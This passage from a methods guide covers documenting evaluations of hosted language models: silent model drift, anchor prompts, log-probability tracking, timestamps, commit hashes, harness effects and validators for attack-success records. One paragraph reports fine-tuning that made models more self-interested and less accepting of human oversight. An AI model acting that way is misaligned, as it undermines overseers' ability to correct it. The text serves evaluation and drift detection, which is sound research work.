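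Facchini says that Google disclosed the redirect only in its changelog, not in the model's responses. This claim is based on Google's documents, because the October run requested gemini-3.8-flash by name and never called the old model. An evaluator who stores the served-model string would at least learn whether that string reveals the switch.

Facchini also coded 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of six companies, as they stood on 29 October 2026.

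| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice for a model in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models; 1 month for others | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
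| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet; Claude Fable 5.1 stays until at least 1 September 2027 |

The sixth company is DeepSeek, whose model Facchini reached through Together AI. OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice that their documentation promises. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the company will announce changes, and the companies can edit their documentation at any time. Facchini was the only person who coded the passages, with help from a language model, so nobody has checked the coding independently.

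Even six months is short for research. An evaluator who tests a model in January and publishes in September may be reporting on a model that readers can no longer query. Testing its successor doesn't check the original result. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded 30,435 euros more. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often, but the gap in the amount shrank to 9,403 euros. An evaluator who reran only the comparison of amounts would conclude that the bias had mostly gone.

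Comparisons between a model and its successor can also mislead, depending on the statistic used. The elite premium of Mistral's new model was more than twice as large as its predecessor's in Cohen's d (0.51 against 0.23), but smaller in euros (19,691 against 24,084). The new model's amounts varied much less, and Cohen's d divides the premium by that variation. Readers who have the individual responses can compute both measures.

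### Changes within a few weeks

Five models kept their names between Facchini's September and October runs, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, clearly changed. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the served-model string, the code and the settings stayed the same. The share of its responses that offered exactly 420,000 euros rose from 4.7% to 28.2%.

The timing of the October run was also odd. The first 1,080 calls took 48 minutes and the remaining 4,320 took 18, so the rate rose more than tenfold. Facchini can't say whether Anthropic changed something or this model varies a lot between runs, because there was only one repeat.

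Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also reports drift under an unchanged identifier. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers when asked whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it, but many models tend to give the same answer to both. Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million calls and split this bias into components, including a preference for the word "yes" or "no" and a preference for whichever option comes first in the prompt.

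Huang followed Claude Sonnet 4.6 for seven weeks through a command-line client with a stable request template. Huang attributes a shift of −0.091 in the model's bias towards the first option, on a scale from −1 to 1, to the passage of time. By comparison, repeating identical prompts to three other models, days or weeks apart, moved their average moral stance by at most 0.007. The comparison is rough because the models and the quantity measured differ, and the −0.091 estimate rests on only 11 matched groups of prompts. If the snapshot's weights stayed fixed, as Anthropic promises, the shift was version drift, or possibly a change in the client, which adds its own text to each request.

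A hosted model can keep the same name while the amount it reasons before answering changes. Huang found that the requested setting is a poor guide to this amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls, and GPT-5.6-Luna at low effort produced none in 60.5%. Reasoning reduced the apparent yes-no bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.70, so a model's scores could change a lot if its provider made it reason more often at the same setting. Storing the number of reasoning tokens for each response would reveal such a change.

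### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

An evaluator can monitor a hosted model for changes by sending it the same small set of anchor prompts, with the same settings, on every collection date. It is best to run the set twice on the first day to get a baseline for chance variation.

The comparison has to use rates or averages, because individual answers vary too much. When Huang repeated identical prompts to GPT-5.6-Luna, 14.4% of the answers changed, but the average stance moved by only 0.001. Random sampling probably caused most of the changes, since answers collected about three days apart agreed 82.5% of the time, no more often than answers collected two weeks apart (85.7%).

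Chishti and colleagues suspected an unannounced infrastructure change when a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They had run each prompt only three to five times, and other responses also passed in one run and failed in another, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

Anchor prompts should include requests that the model refuses only some of the time. In Huang's data, the wording of a question made a large difference when the model's answers were close to evenly split and hardly any when they were nearly all the same. The same probably applies to attacks. If the model's filter or weights become slightly more permissive, the model may still refuse a request it always refused before, while a request that succeeded half the time would show the change sooner.

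Reporting separate scores for different kinds of prompt also helps. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan fine-tuned models on harmful advice. The overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the models had become more self-interested and less accepting of human oversight. In later runs Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data, which shows how large a change must be for a set of prompts to detect it. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

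These experiments also showed that anchor prompts can miss a change if the model reasons first. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on data that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who can set the reasoning mode should run the anchor prompts both ways.

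The main drawback of repeating an evaluation on different dates is cost, because detecting a 5-point rise in attack success can take hundreds of trials on each date. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day on a general benchmark. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing whole distributions

A hosted model's answers can get longer or change in wording without affecting its score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) compare the responses themselves, using a method called Model Equality Testing. Chauvin and colleagues describe it as a test of whether two interfaces, or one interface on two dates, draw responses from the same distribution.

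The test needs a measure k of how similar two texts are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin base it on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts differ. If x and x′ are responses from the first date, and y and y′ from the second, the difference between the dates is

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over pairs of responses to the same prompt. If nothing has changed, responses from different dates resemble each other as much as responses from the same date, and D is close to 0. In the original set-up, the evaluator samples up to 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts at temperature 1. The test needs nothing from the provider except text, so it works with any hosted model.

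### Tracking log probabilities

Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. These contain much more information than the sampled token alone. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a very cheap test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output.

The log probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, so the test compares averages. The evaluator sends the prompt N times on each date. For every token i that appears in any of the lists, the test computes the average log probability on the first date, a_i, and on the second, b_i. If a token is missing from one response's list, the test uses the lowest value in that list instead. With m different tokens, the test statistic is the average gap:

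S = (1/m) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Suppose only two tokens appear. One averages −0.50 on the first date and −0.62 on the second, and the other averages −1.20 and −1.02. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.18, so S, their average, is 0.15. To see whether chance could produce an S this large, the test mixes the responses from both dates, repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups, and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the observed 0.15.

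Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered copies of each model by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding noise. They used ten responses per prompt from each copy and each original. They compared three methods by their AUC, the probability that comparing an altered model with the original gives a higher value than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

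| Method | AUC | Smallest share of removed weights it detects well | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | about 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

Log-probability tracking is clearly the cheapest method, but its lead in AUC over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap. It could sometimes detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. A complete comparison of two dates uses 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens, which costs about 0.03 cents at the study's prices. An evaluator could easily add this check to the start and end of every run.

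The method depends on the provider's cooperation. Of the 710 model endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter in 2025, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, including all the xAI models, several from OpenAI and many open-weight models. Providers can also obstruct the test. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

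Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so public weights don't guarantee a stable hosted service. They flagged only large, sudden shifts and probably missed smaller ones. None of the changes has been independently confirmed. Of the four companies they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

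The tracking study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. This doesn't contradict Facchini's result for gpt-4.1, because most of the year between Facchini's first two runs came after the tracking ended. But the study did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure during the second half of 2025, which is another reason to record the platform.

Like a changed fingerprint, a shift in log probabilities doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. The test can also miss a change that matters a great deal in security work. If a provider adds a classifier that blocks only harmful requests, the response to "x" will presumably stay the same. Log-probability tracking is therefore most useful as a cheap, frequent check for changes, alongside anchor prompts that contain real attacks. Fingerprints can provide another check where a provider still returns them.

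### Which date to store

The record needs the dates when the model produced its responses, because the publication date can be much later. Facchini's paper is from November 2026, but some of its results are from September 2025, and three of the four models in that run became unavailable between those dates.

The start and end times should be in UTC, because a local date can be ambiguous when a provider changes a model. At nine in the morning on 8 October in Tokyo, it was still 7 October in California, so a reader can't tell from "8 October" alone whether a call to gemini-3.7-flash came before or after the redirect. Chishti and colleagues log the model name with a timestamp such as 2026-01-26T10:00Z, where the Z means UTC.

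A timestamp for every response is better than a single date, because a model can change during a run. With timestamps, an evaluator can compare the first half of the run with the second. In Facchini's September 2026 data, the elite premium of gpt-5.6-sol was 0.27 in the first half and 0.42 in the second, although with so many comparisons the difference may be chance.

Timestamps can't correct for testing conditions one after another. Facchini ran the six pitches in a fixed order, so a difference between two pitches could also come from a change in the model over those hours. For future studies, Facchini recommends randomizing the order of the pitches and alternating between models, which spreads any change over all the conditions.

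If a hosted judge model scores the responses, the record also needs the scoring dates, since scoring may take place weeks after the responses are generated. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel when the same judge scores the responses from before and after a change. This argument fails if the judge has changed too. An evaluator who has stored the old responses can avoid the problem by having one judge score both sets on the same day.

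A reader who has the date and the model name can check the provider's changelog for retirements and redirects. But providers don't date many of the changes they make to how they serve models. To detect those, the reader needs anchor results or log probabilities recorded at the time of the evaluation, because nobody can collect them later.

Recording the date of an evaluation does not preserve the system that was tested. Once OpenAI shuts down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, readers will be able to recompute Facchini's results from the stored responses but not rerun the test. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models for as long as the company exists, but readers would still depend on Anthropic to run them. DeepSeek-V3.1 has open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, though not with the server configuration Together AI used in September 2025.

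## The code revision behind prompts, settings and scoring

If two scores differ for reasons other than the model, the items or the date, the evaluator's program may have changed. Biderman and colleagues report that the two prompt styles that gave Mistral-7B such different scores on the same science questions differ by only two lines in a configuration file. A results table has no room for such details, so the record needs a reference to the exact code.

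### What the harness decides

| Decision | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | A model may know the answer but fail to follow the format |
| Worked (few-shot) examples | Different examples lead to different responses |
| Token limit and stop rules | A response that ends before the answer counts as wrong |
| Answer parsing | The harness may miss a correct answer or pick up the wrong one |
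| Retries | Resending a request after an unreadable reply gives the model another attempt |
| Tools and context management | An agent may lose the early steps of a long task |
| Scoring rule | The same outputs can give different results |
| Judge prompt | A stricter wording lowers the number of responses that count as successes |

A prompt template can completely hide a model's ability. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open-weight model, on an easier set of science questions. It scored 72.4% when the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, but 26.5%, about the level of guessing, when it had to pick a letter. Its responses showed that it wasn't following the letter format.

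Scoring rules also differ in ways that papers often leave out. To score a multiple-choice question by probability, a harness adds up the log probabilities of each answer's tokens and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose "gold" is one token with a log probability of −2.0, and "iron oxide" is two tokens with −1.2 each. "Gold" wins, because "iron oxide" totals −2.4. But a sum penalises long answers, so some harnesses divide it by the number of tokens. "Iron oxide" then wins, with −1.2 against −2.0. The harness lm-eval can report accuracy using the raw sum, as acc, and using the sum divided by the answer's length in bytes, as acc_norm.

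When an evaluation uses a judge model, the judge's instructions are part of the scoring rule. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compares ways of having a model check clinical notes for missing facts. A design that checks each fact separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes, while one that does the same work in a single call flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Rewording the simpler judges' prompts changed how readily they flagged notes but didn't make them usefully better at finding the flawed ones. A new judge prompt can therefore change an attack success rate, just as a new judge model can.

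### What one parser change does

Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions, and the harness has to find the chosen letter in each response. The old parser looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter. The new one takes the last standalone capital letter from A to D.

| Response | Correct answer | Old parser finds | New parser finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: C" | C | C (right) | C (right) |
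| "The answer is (B)." | B | nothing (wrong) | B (right) |
| "It must be D." | D | nothing (wrong) | D (right) |
| "Answer: A. Option B is close." | A | A (right) | B (wrong) |
| "I would choose C." | A | nothing (wrong) | C (wrong) |

The score rises from 40% to 60%, although the model, questions and responses are the same. The new parser also introduces an error in the fourth row. A reader who has only the two scores might conclude that the model had improved. Applying both parsers to the stored responses would show that the change in parser raised the score.

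Real parser changes can have larger effects. The release notes for lm-eval 0.4.2 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*) list a parser update that raised the score on the English part of MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, from 0 to 50%. Another update in the same release raised the model Orca 2 from 0% to 42% on a set of reasoning tasks, but it changed the prompts as well as the parser, so the parser may not account for the whole gain. A score of zero makes people look for a bug, but a parser that misses one correct answer in twenty could go unnoticed for years.

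Bugs elsewhere in a harness have similar effects. EleutherAI's *Releases* describes a bug in lm-eval 0.4.0 that sometimes cut responses off too early, which the developers fixed in the next version. Versions before 0.4.2 also reported standard errors that were too large for groups of tasks such as MMLU, so a score's reported standard error can depend on the code revision too.

### How a commit hash identifies code

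Git calculates a hash from the content of each file, by default 40 hexadecimal digits long. A file that contains only the line "version 1" has a hash that starts with 83baae6, and changing the line to "version 2" gives one that starts with 1f7a7a4. Git then hashes each folder's list of file names and file hashes. Finally, it hashes a commit record containing the hashes of the top folder and the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. Changing one character in a parser therefore changes the hash of its file, of every folder above it and of the commit. Anyone with a copy of the repository can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the code is the same.

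A maintainer can move a branch or tag to another commit, so neither is guaranteed to identify the code behind a result. A tag such as "v0.4.2" is easier to recognise than a full commit hash, though, so it makes sense to store both.

The hash identifies the files as they were at the last commit. If an evaluator edits the parser and runs the test before committing the edit, the working tree is "dirty", and Git still reports the hash of the older code. In the example above, the record would show 60% beside the hash of the code that gives 40%. A reader who downloads that commit and gets 40% will probably suspect the model or the data. The hash of a dirty tree is therefore worse than no hash, unless the record also shows that some changes were uncommitted.

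Such an edit can be a single line. Biderman and colleagues published two configuration files for MMLU that differ only in the line that determines whether the harness compares the letters A to D or the full answers. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% with the letters and 48.3% with the full answers. Both files have the task version 0.0, and the researchers ran both with lm-eval 0.4.2, so a reader can tell which setting produced which score from the published files but not from the version numbers.

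A harness can prevent the problem by not starting if the working tree has uncommitted changes. It could instead save the output of `git diff`, but that leaves out new files not yet added to Git. Ignored files, which are often local settings, don't appear in `git status` by default either. It is simpler and safer to commit everything relevant before each run, to a scratch branch if necessary.

The software itself should write the git hash into the results, because people forget which version they ran. LIGO's *Write git-hash and/or version number into results and log files*, a request from developers in gravitational-wave astronomy, gives this reason.

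### What the commit leaves out

Even a clean commit covers only the files in one repository, and an evaluation depends on much else.

| Outside the commit | Remedy | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Installed packages | A lock file with the exact version and hash of every package | System libraries |
| Dataset | The dataset's revision and a hash of the files used | Nothing in the data, if someone keeps a copy |
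| Settings or prompts fetched from a server | A saved copy of what arrived, with its hash | Anything that happens on the server |
| Operating system and its libraries | A container image, identified by its digest | The host's kernel and graphics driver |
| Hardware | A note of the processor type, the number of processors and the driver | The hardware itself, which nobody can package |

Package versions matter because the evaluation harness is often an installed package. Many evaluators write a short script that calls lm-eval. The commit of their repository identifies the script, but the prompts and parsers come from whichever version of lm-eval they installed. If a requirements file lists "lm-eval" without a version, pip installs the newest release available that day. A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need.

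The configuration files from Biderman and colleagues also omit the dataset revision. They identify the science questions only as `allenai/ai2_arc`, a repository on Hugging Face, so a rerun downloads the current version, which may not be the one the original run used. Evaluators can detect any change by comparing hashes of the downloaded files. This works for private test sets too, since an evaluator can publish the hash without the questions.

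Recording a revision doesn't guarantee that the software used it. EleutherAI's release notes for lm-eval 0.4.6 include a fix to the revision setting for tokenizers under vLLM. In earlier versions, an evaluator could apparently request a specific model revision without the setting reaching the tokenizer correctly.

A container packages the program with its libraries and most of the operating system. Like a Git tag, the name of a container image can later refer to something else, so the record should include the digest, which is a hash of the image. The container still runs on the host's processor, which can affect a score even if rounding does not. In FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, a model submits its answer as a Python function, which has 30 seconds to run on "typical commodity hardware", according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct but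 slow function could pass on one machine and fail on another. Epoch AI also lists exact versions of the eight mathematical and scientific packages that the model can use, since a different version could change what the model's code returns.

People also make decisions during an evaluation that the code repository doesn't record automatically. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks and has several reviewers check suspected cheating before they settle the scores. Storing the original verdict, the corrected one and the reason for the change lets others check such decisions.

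### Run code, analysis code and data

Three results from 2026 show why it helps to know which part of an evaluation changed. If the code that runs the model changed, the evaluator has to call the model again to get comparable results. If the analysis code changed, recomputing from stored results is enough. A change in the data may require either.

The first of these is the run code of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, its creator, the non-profit ARC Prize, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes them to two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations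 so that the model can keep using earlier work.

ARC Prize also requested different amounts of reasoning for the two headline scores, using the "max" setting for the first and "high" for the second. The full results separate the two effects.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
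| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the choice of harness changes scores by 36 to 81 percentage points. It also changes whether more reasoning appears to help. Across effort levels, scores span 45 points with the Standard harness but only about 3 with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with that harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the explanation credible.

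Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did so too. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement gives the 99.9% without naming the harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

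ARC Prize publishes its testing code and now labels each score with its harness. A commit hash would also identify the version of that harness. But the Provider Adapter scores also depend on compaction, which is a feature of OpenAI's interface, and on preserved reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. OpenAI can change either one without the commit changing.

Both harnesses are valid. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For testing an attack on a deployed agent, the harness closest to the product is probably better. A cruder harness that deletes early messages, for example, may also delete the malicious instruction planted in them.

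METR's correction of March 2026 changed only analysis code. METR estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to each agent's results on about 230 tasks. The probability of success on a task of length t is

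p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (ln h − ln t)))

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The fit is supposed to find the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. Until 3 March, however, the code maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The β² term penalises steep curves, so the fitted curves were too shallow. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

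For the most capable models, a curve that is too shallow reaches 50% too late, at lengths where METR has few tasks to constrain it. Correcting this reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, the old code tended to make the 50% horizon too short, so it would have exaggerated the progress from weak to strong models. The old code also made the 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), too short for models in general. If the 50% horizon h is 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes when β is 1 but only about 11 when β is 0.8.

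A 20% change is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it, but this was a systematic error that shifted the estimates for all the strongest models in the same direction. Other choices in the analysis matter even more. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

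METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so a reader can recompute the horizons with both values of C without running an agent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced that version name in January to mark the expansion of METR's tasks from 170 to 228. METR kept the name after the March correction, so two different values for one model can both carry the label "Time Horizon 1.1". A reader can tell them apart by the date of the analysis or its commit.

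In FrontierMath, the data changed. Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a second version with 135 corrected problems and removed 12 others, affecting 147 of the original 350 (42%). In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

Such errors can limit the highest possible score. If all 19 of the flawed Tier 4 problems had had wrong answer keys, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62%. The actual limit is unknown, since some of the errors may have been in the questions. Epoch AI can rescore the stored answers if only the answer key was wrong, but it has to rerun the model if the wording of the question changed.

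The percentage alone doesn't show which version of the problem set was used. OpenAI's launch summary gives GPT-6 Astra 98% on Tier 4, presumably on the revised set. Solving 42 of its 43 problems would round to 98%, but so would solving 49 of the original 50. The harness's commit doesn't identify the version either if the problems are stored outside its repository, so the record also needs the dataset version.

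### Why implementations diverged and what maintainers changed

FrontierMath has one maintainer and one official implementation. Many older benchmarks were released before researchers tested language models by prompting them, so they came with no code for doing it, and each group wrote its own. The GPT-3 paper had the model complete "Question: … Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The MMLU paper listed the options and asked for a letter. Until version 0.4.0, lm-eval combined the two methods for MMLU by listing the options but comparing the probabilities of the full answers.

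Biderman and colleagues describe the result as a game of telephone, in which each reimplementation loses some details. They cite a 2023 comparison in which the original MMLU code and two widely used harnesses, lm-eval and HELM, gave very different scores and ranked the models differently. In their own test, Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B on MMLU by 19 points with the hybrid prompt and by 33 points with the original prompt, which raised Mistral's score and lowered Falcon's. They could only infer which prompt the Mistral and Llama developers had used for the science questions, by checking which style produced scores similar to the developers' own.

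"Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models" advises researchers to release their exact evaluation code, and not to copy scores from other papers unless they can verify that the same code produced them. Publishing the prompts is necessary but not enough, because the parser and the averaging method can also change the score. On MMLU, averaging over all questions instead of over the 57 subjects changes the score by several points.

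Maintainers have since made such changes easier to notice. Sutawika and colleagues added the start date and details of the software environment to the results that lm-eval saves. Task configurations in lm-eval also have a version field. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out a stricter scheme for more than 200 evaluations that run on the UK AISI's Inspect framework. Each task has a version such as 2-A. The number goes up whenever a bug fix or a change to the prompt, data or scoring could make new results incomparable with old ones. The letter advances when the task's settings change in a way that could break existing commands. Maintainers have to explain each new version in a changelog.

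This scheme works only if a maintainer recognises that a change affects the results. *MMLU Redux and Fixing the caching*, from another evaluation harness, lighteval, describes an automatic alternative. Lighteval stores responses for reuse, and now hashes each task's configuration to avoid mixing responses from different versions. The hash catches any change in the configuration, including harmless ones, but not a bug fix elsewhere in the program. It is worth storing both a version number and the commit, because the version number shows whether the maintainers consider two results comparable and the commit lets readers check.

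### Private and deleted repositories

A commit hash is little help to a reader who can't get the code. Evaluators may keep a repository private because it contains unpublished attacks or depends on internal systems, and public repositories can disappear. A repository that is still public may also lack the hash stored with the results. For example, some researchers combine many commits into one before publication or copy the final files into a new repository, and both create new hashes.

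An outsider can't inspect the parser with a hash alone. The hash still helps the evaluator's own team find the version it ran. If the team later releases the repository with its history, readers can also use the hash to check that the code is the version the team recorded at the time. For a published score, though, the hash is a weak substitute for the code itself.

Archiving the code keeps it available if the original repository is deleted. Zenodo, a research archive hosted by CERN, holds a 2.3-megabyte zip file of lm-eval 0.4.2 that Sutawika and colleagues deposited. Readers can use the checksum listed with it to check that their download is intact. The deposit should also state the commit hash, since a zip file of the code normally lacks the repository's history. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, keeps the history too, and readers can look up a commit there by its Git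 hash.

Private code is harder for outsiders to check, but an evaluator can deposit a copy that only reviewers or auditors can access. Often only part of the repository needs protection. The parser, the scoring rule and the judge's prompt rarely contain anything dangerous, and a reader needs them to recompute a score from stored outputs.

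## How software stores the record and how a failed rerun is diagnosed

The harnesses lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval) and Inspect record most of the five fields automatically. The lm-eval names below come from its *Entry Points*, which includes the source code of the function that runs an evaluation. The Inspect names come from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*.

| Field | lm-eval writes | Inspect writes | The user has to add |
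|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | `config.model`, `config.model_args` | `eval.model`, `eval.model_args`; the model that answered, in each sample's `output` | With lm-eval, the served-model string |
| Seed | `random_seed`, `numpy_seed`, `torch_seed` and `fewshot_seed`, all under `config` | `eval.config.sample_shuffle`; any sampling seed, in `eval.model_generate_config` | Whether the provider supports a sampling seed |
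| Sample size | `config.limit`; every response, unless the user turns this off | `eval.config.epochs` (draws per item); `total_samples`, `completed_samples`, `scored_samples` and `unscored_samples`, under `results` | Reasons for any exclusions after the run |
| Date | `date`, the start time | `stats.started_at` and `stats.completed_at`; both times for each sample too | With lm-eval, the time of the last response |
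| Code revision | `git_hash` | `eval.revision`, with `origin`, `commit` and `dirty`; `eval.packages` | With lm-eval, a dirty flag; with Inspect, a hash of the dataset |

When the user selects a model by name, lm-eval's `config.model` holds only an alias for a type of model, and `config.model_args` identifies the particular one. The documentation's example is `pretrained=EleutherAI/pythia-1.3B,revision=main`. Since `main` is a branch, this doesn't identify the weights by itself, although lm-eval adds more detail if the software that loads the model supplies it. None of the four seeds is for a hosted model's token sampling. The function that looks up `git_hash` receives no path, so the hash presumably belongs to the repository the user is working in, which may not be lm-eval's.

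Inspect's `dirty` flag covers untracked files as well as uncommitted changes. Inspect records the dataset less thoroughly, listing its name, location and sample IDs but not a hash of its contents. If the dataset has no IDs of its own, Inspect numbers the items in order, so a change in row order gives the same number to a different item. Batzner and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind when they repeated fourteen benchmarks from the HELM harness with three models. On one benchmark, the official run and the repeat used the same recipe but had no items in common, because the row order had changed in the data-processing software.

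An Inspect log can also contain responses from different dates. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a retry after a crash reuses the samples that the first attempt completed, so the times for each sample are more reliable than those for the run. Users can also change some settings during a run. Inspect records these changes separately and leaves the launch settings at the top of the log.

A time field doesn't always contain a date. The example result file in Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* has a `start_time` of 620979.88. Read as a Unix timestamp, which counts seconds from the start of 1970, this would be 8 January 1970. The value is presumably from a running counter, which gives the length of the run but not its date.

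Converting logs to a shared format can make dates less clear. Batzner and colleagues propose a format with converters for lm-eval and Inspect, but it requires only the record's creation time and makes the evaluation date optional. A copy of their database on Hugging Face includes a score for the alias `mistral-small-latest` on GAIA, a test of AI assistants. The record was created in April 2026, but the timestamp in its ID, apparently from the original run, is from April 2025. A reader who used the wrong date could look up the wrong version of the model. Other rows list the Inspect version as `0.3.80.dev25+g91a50728.d20250331`. By a common convention for Python packages, the suffix `d20250331` means the code had uncommitted changes on 31 March 2025.

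### A complete row

The following record describes an invented run in which 18 of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The hashes are shortened to fit the page.

```json
{
  "run_id": "r-0610",
  "successes": 18,
  "items_planned": 100,
  "items_scored": 100,
  "draws_per_item": 1,
  "platform": "provider API",
  "model_requested": "example-chat-2026-03-02",
  "model_served": "example-chat-2026-03-02",
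  "temperature": 1.0,
  "seeds": {"items": 42, "search": null, "sampling": null},
  "sampling_seed_supported": false,
  "started_at": "2026-06-10T09:00:04Z",
  "completed_at": "2026-06-10T09:41:37Z",
  "commit": "5f0c2e91ab37",
  "dirty": false,
  "dataset_sha256": "b81d3a60c94e",
  "judge": {
    "model_requested": "example-judge",
    "model_served": "example-judge-2026-04-20",
    "prompt_sha256": "07e4cc15d2f8",
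    "scored_at": "2026-06-10T10:05:00Z"
  },
  "outputs": "runs/r-0610/samples.jsonl",
  "outputs_sha256": "e2960fb7713a"
}
```

The search seed is null because the attack prompts are fixed, and the sampling seed is null because the provider's interface doesn't accept one. The file under `outputs` has one line per request, with the request's identifier, the prompt as sent, the response, the model that answered and the judge's verdict. The remaining settings are in a configuration file included in the commit.

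### Rejecting an incomplete row

A validator is a program that checks each row before the team accepts it. It can start by comparing the row with a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each must contain. A row fails if it lacks `dirty` or has "no" where the schema requires true or false. Empty values need a separate rule. Here, a null sampling seed is acceptable only because `sampling_seed_supported` is false.

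The validator can then check whether the values fit together. The run has to end after it starts, and 100 scored items with one draw each require 100 lines in the output file. In *JudgeArena*, a mismatch between the stored item count and the number of rows in the results file shows that the run stopped early or left items out. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), on auditing AI agents, describes a validator that also opens the bundle and confirms that every listed file exists, its hash matches, and all the files have the same run ID.

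*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide, recommends running such checks in continuous integration, the automated tests that many software teams run on every change. Its checks reject a run if a required field or the scorer's version is missing, a hash doesn't resolve, or the record contains a revision that can move, such as `main`. The example in lm-eval's documentation would fail that last check. The guide also advises creating the record at launch and completing it afterwards, so that a crash leaves an unfinished record, which is easier to notice than a missing one.

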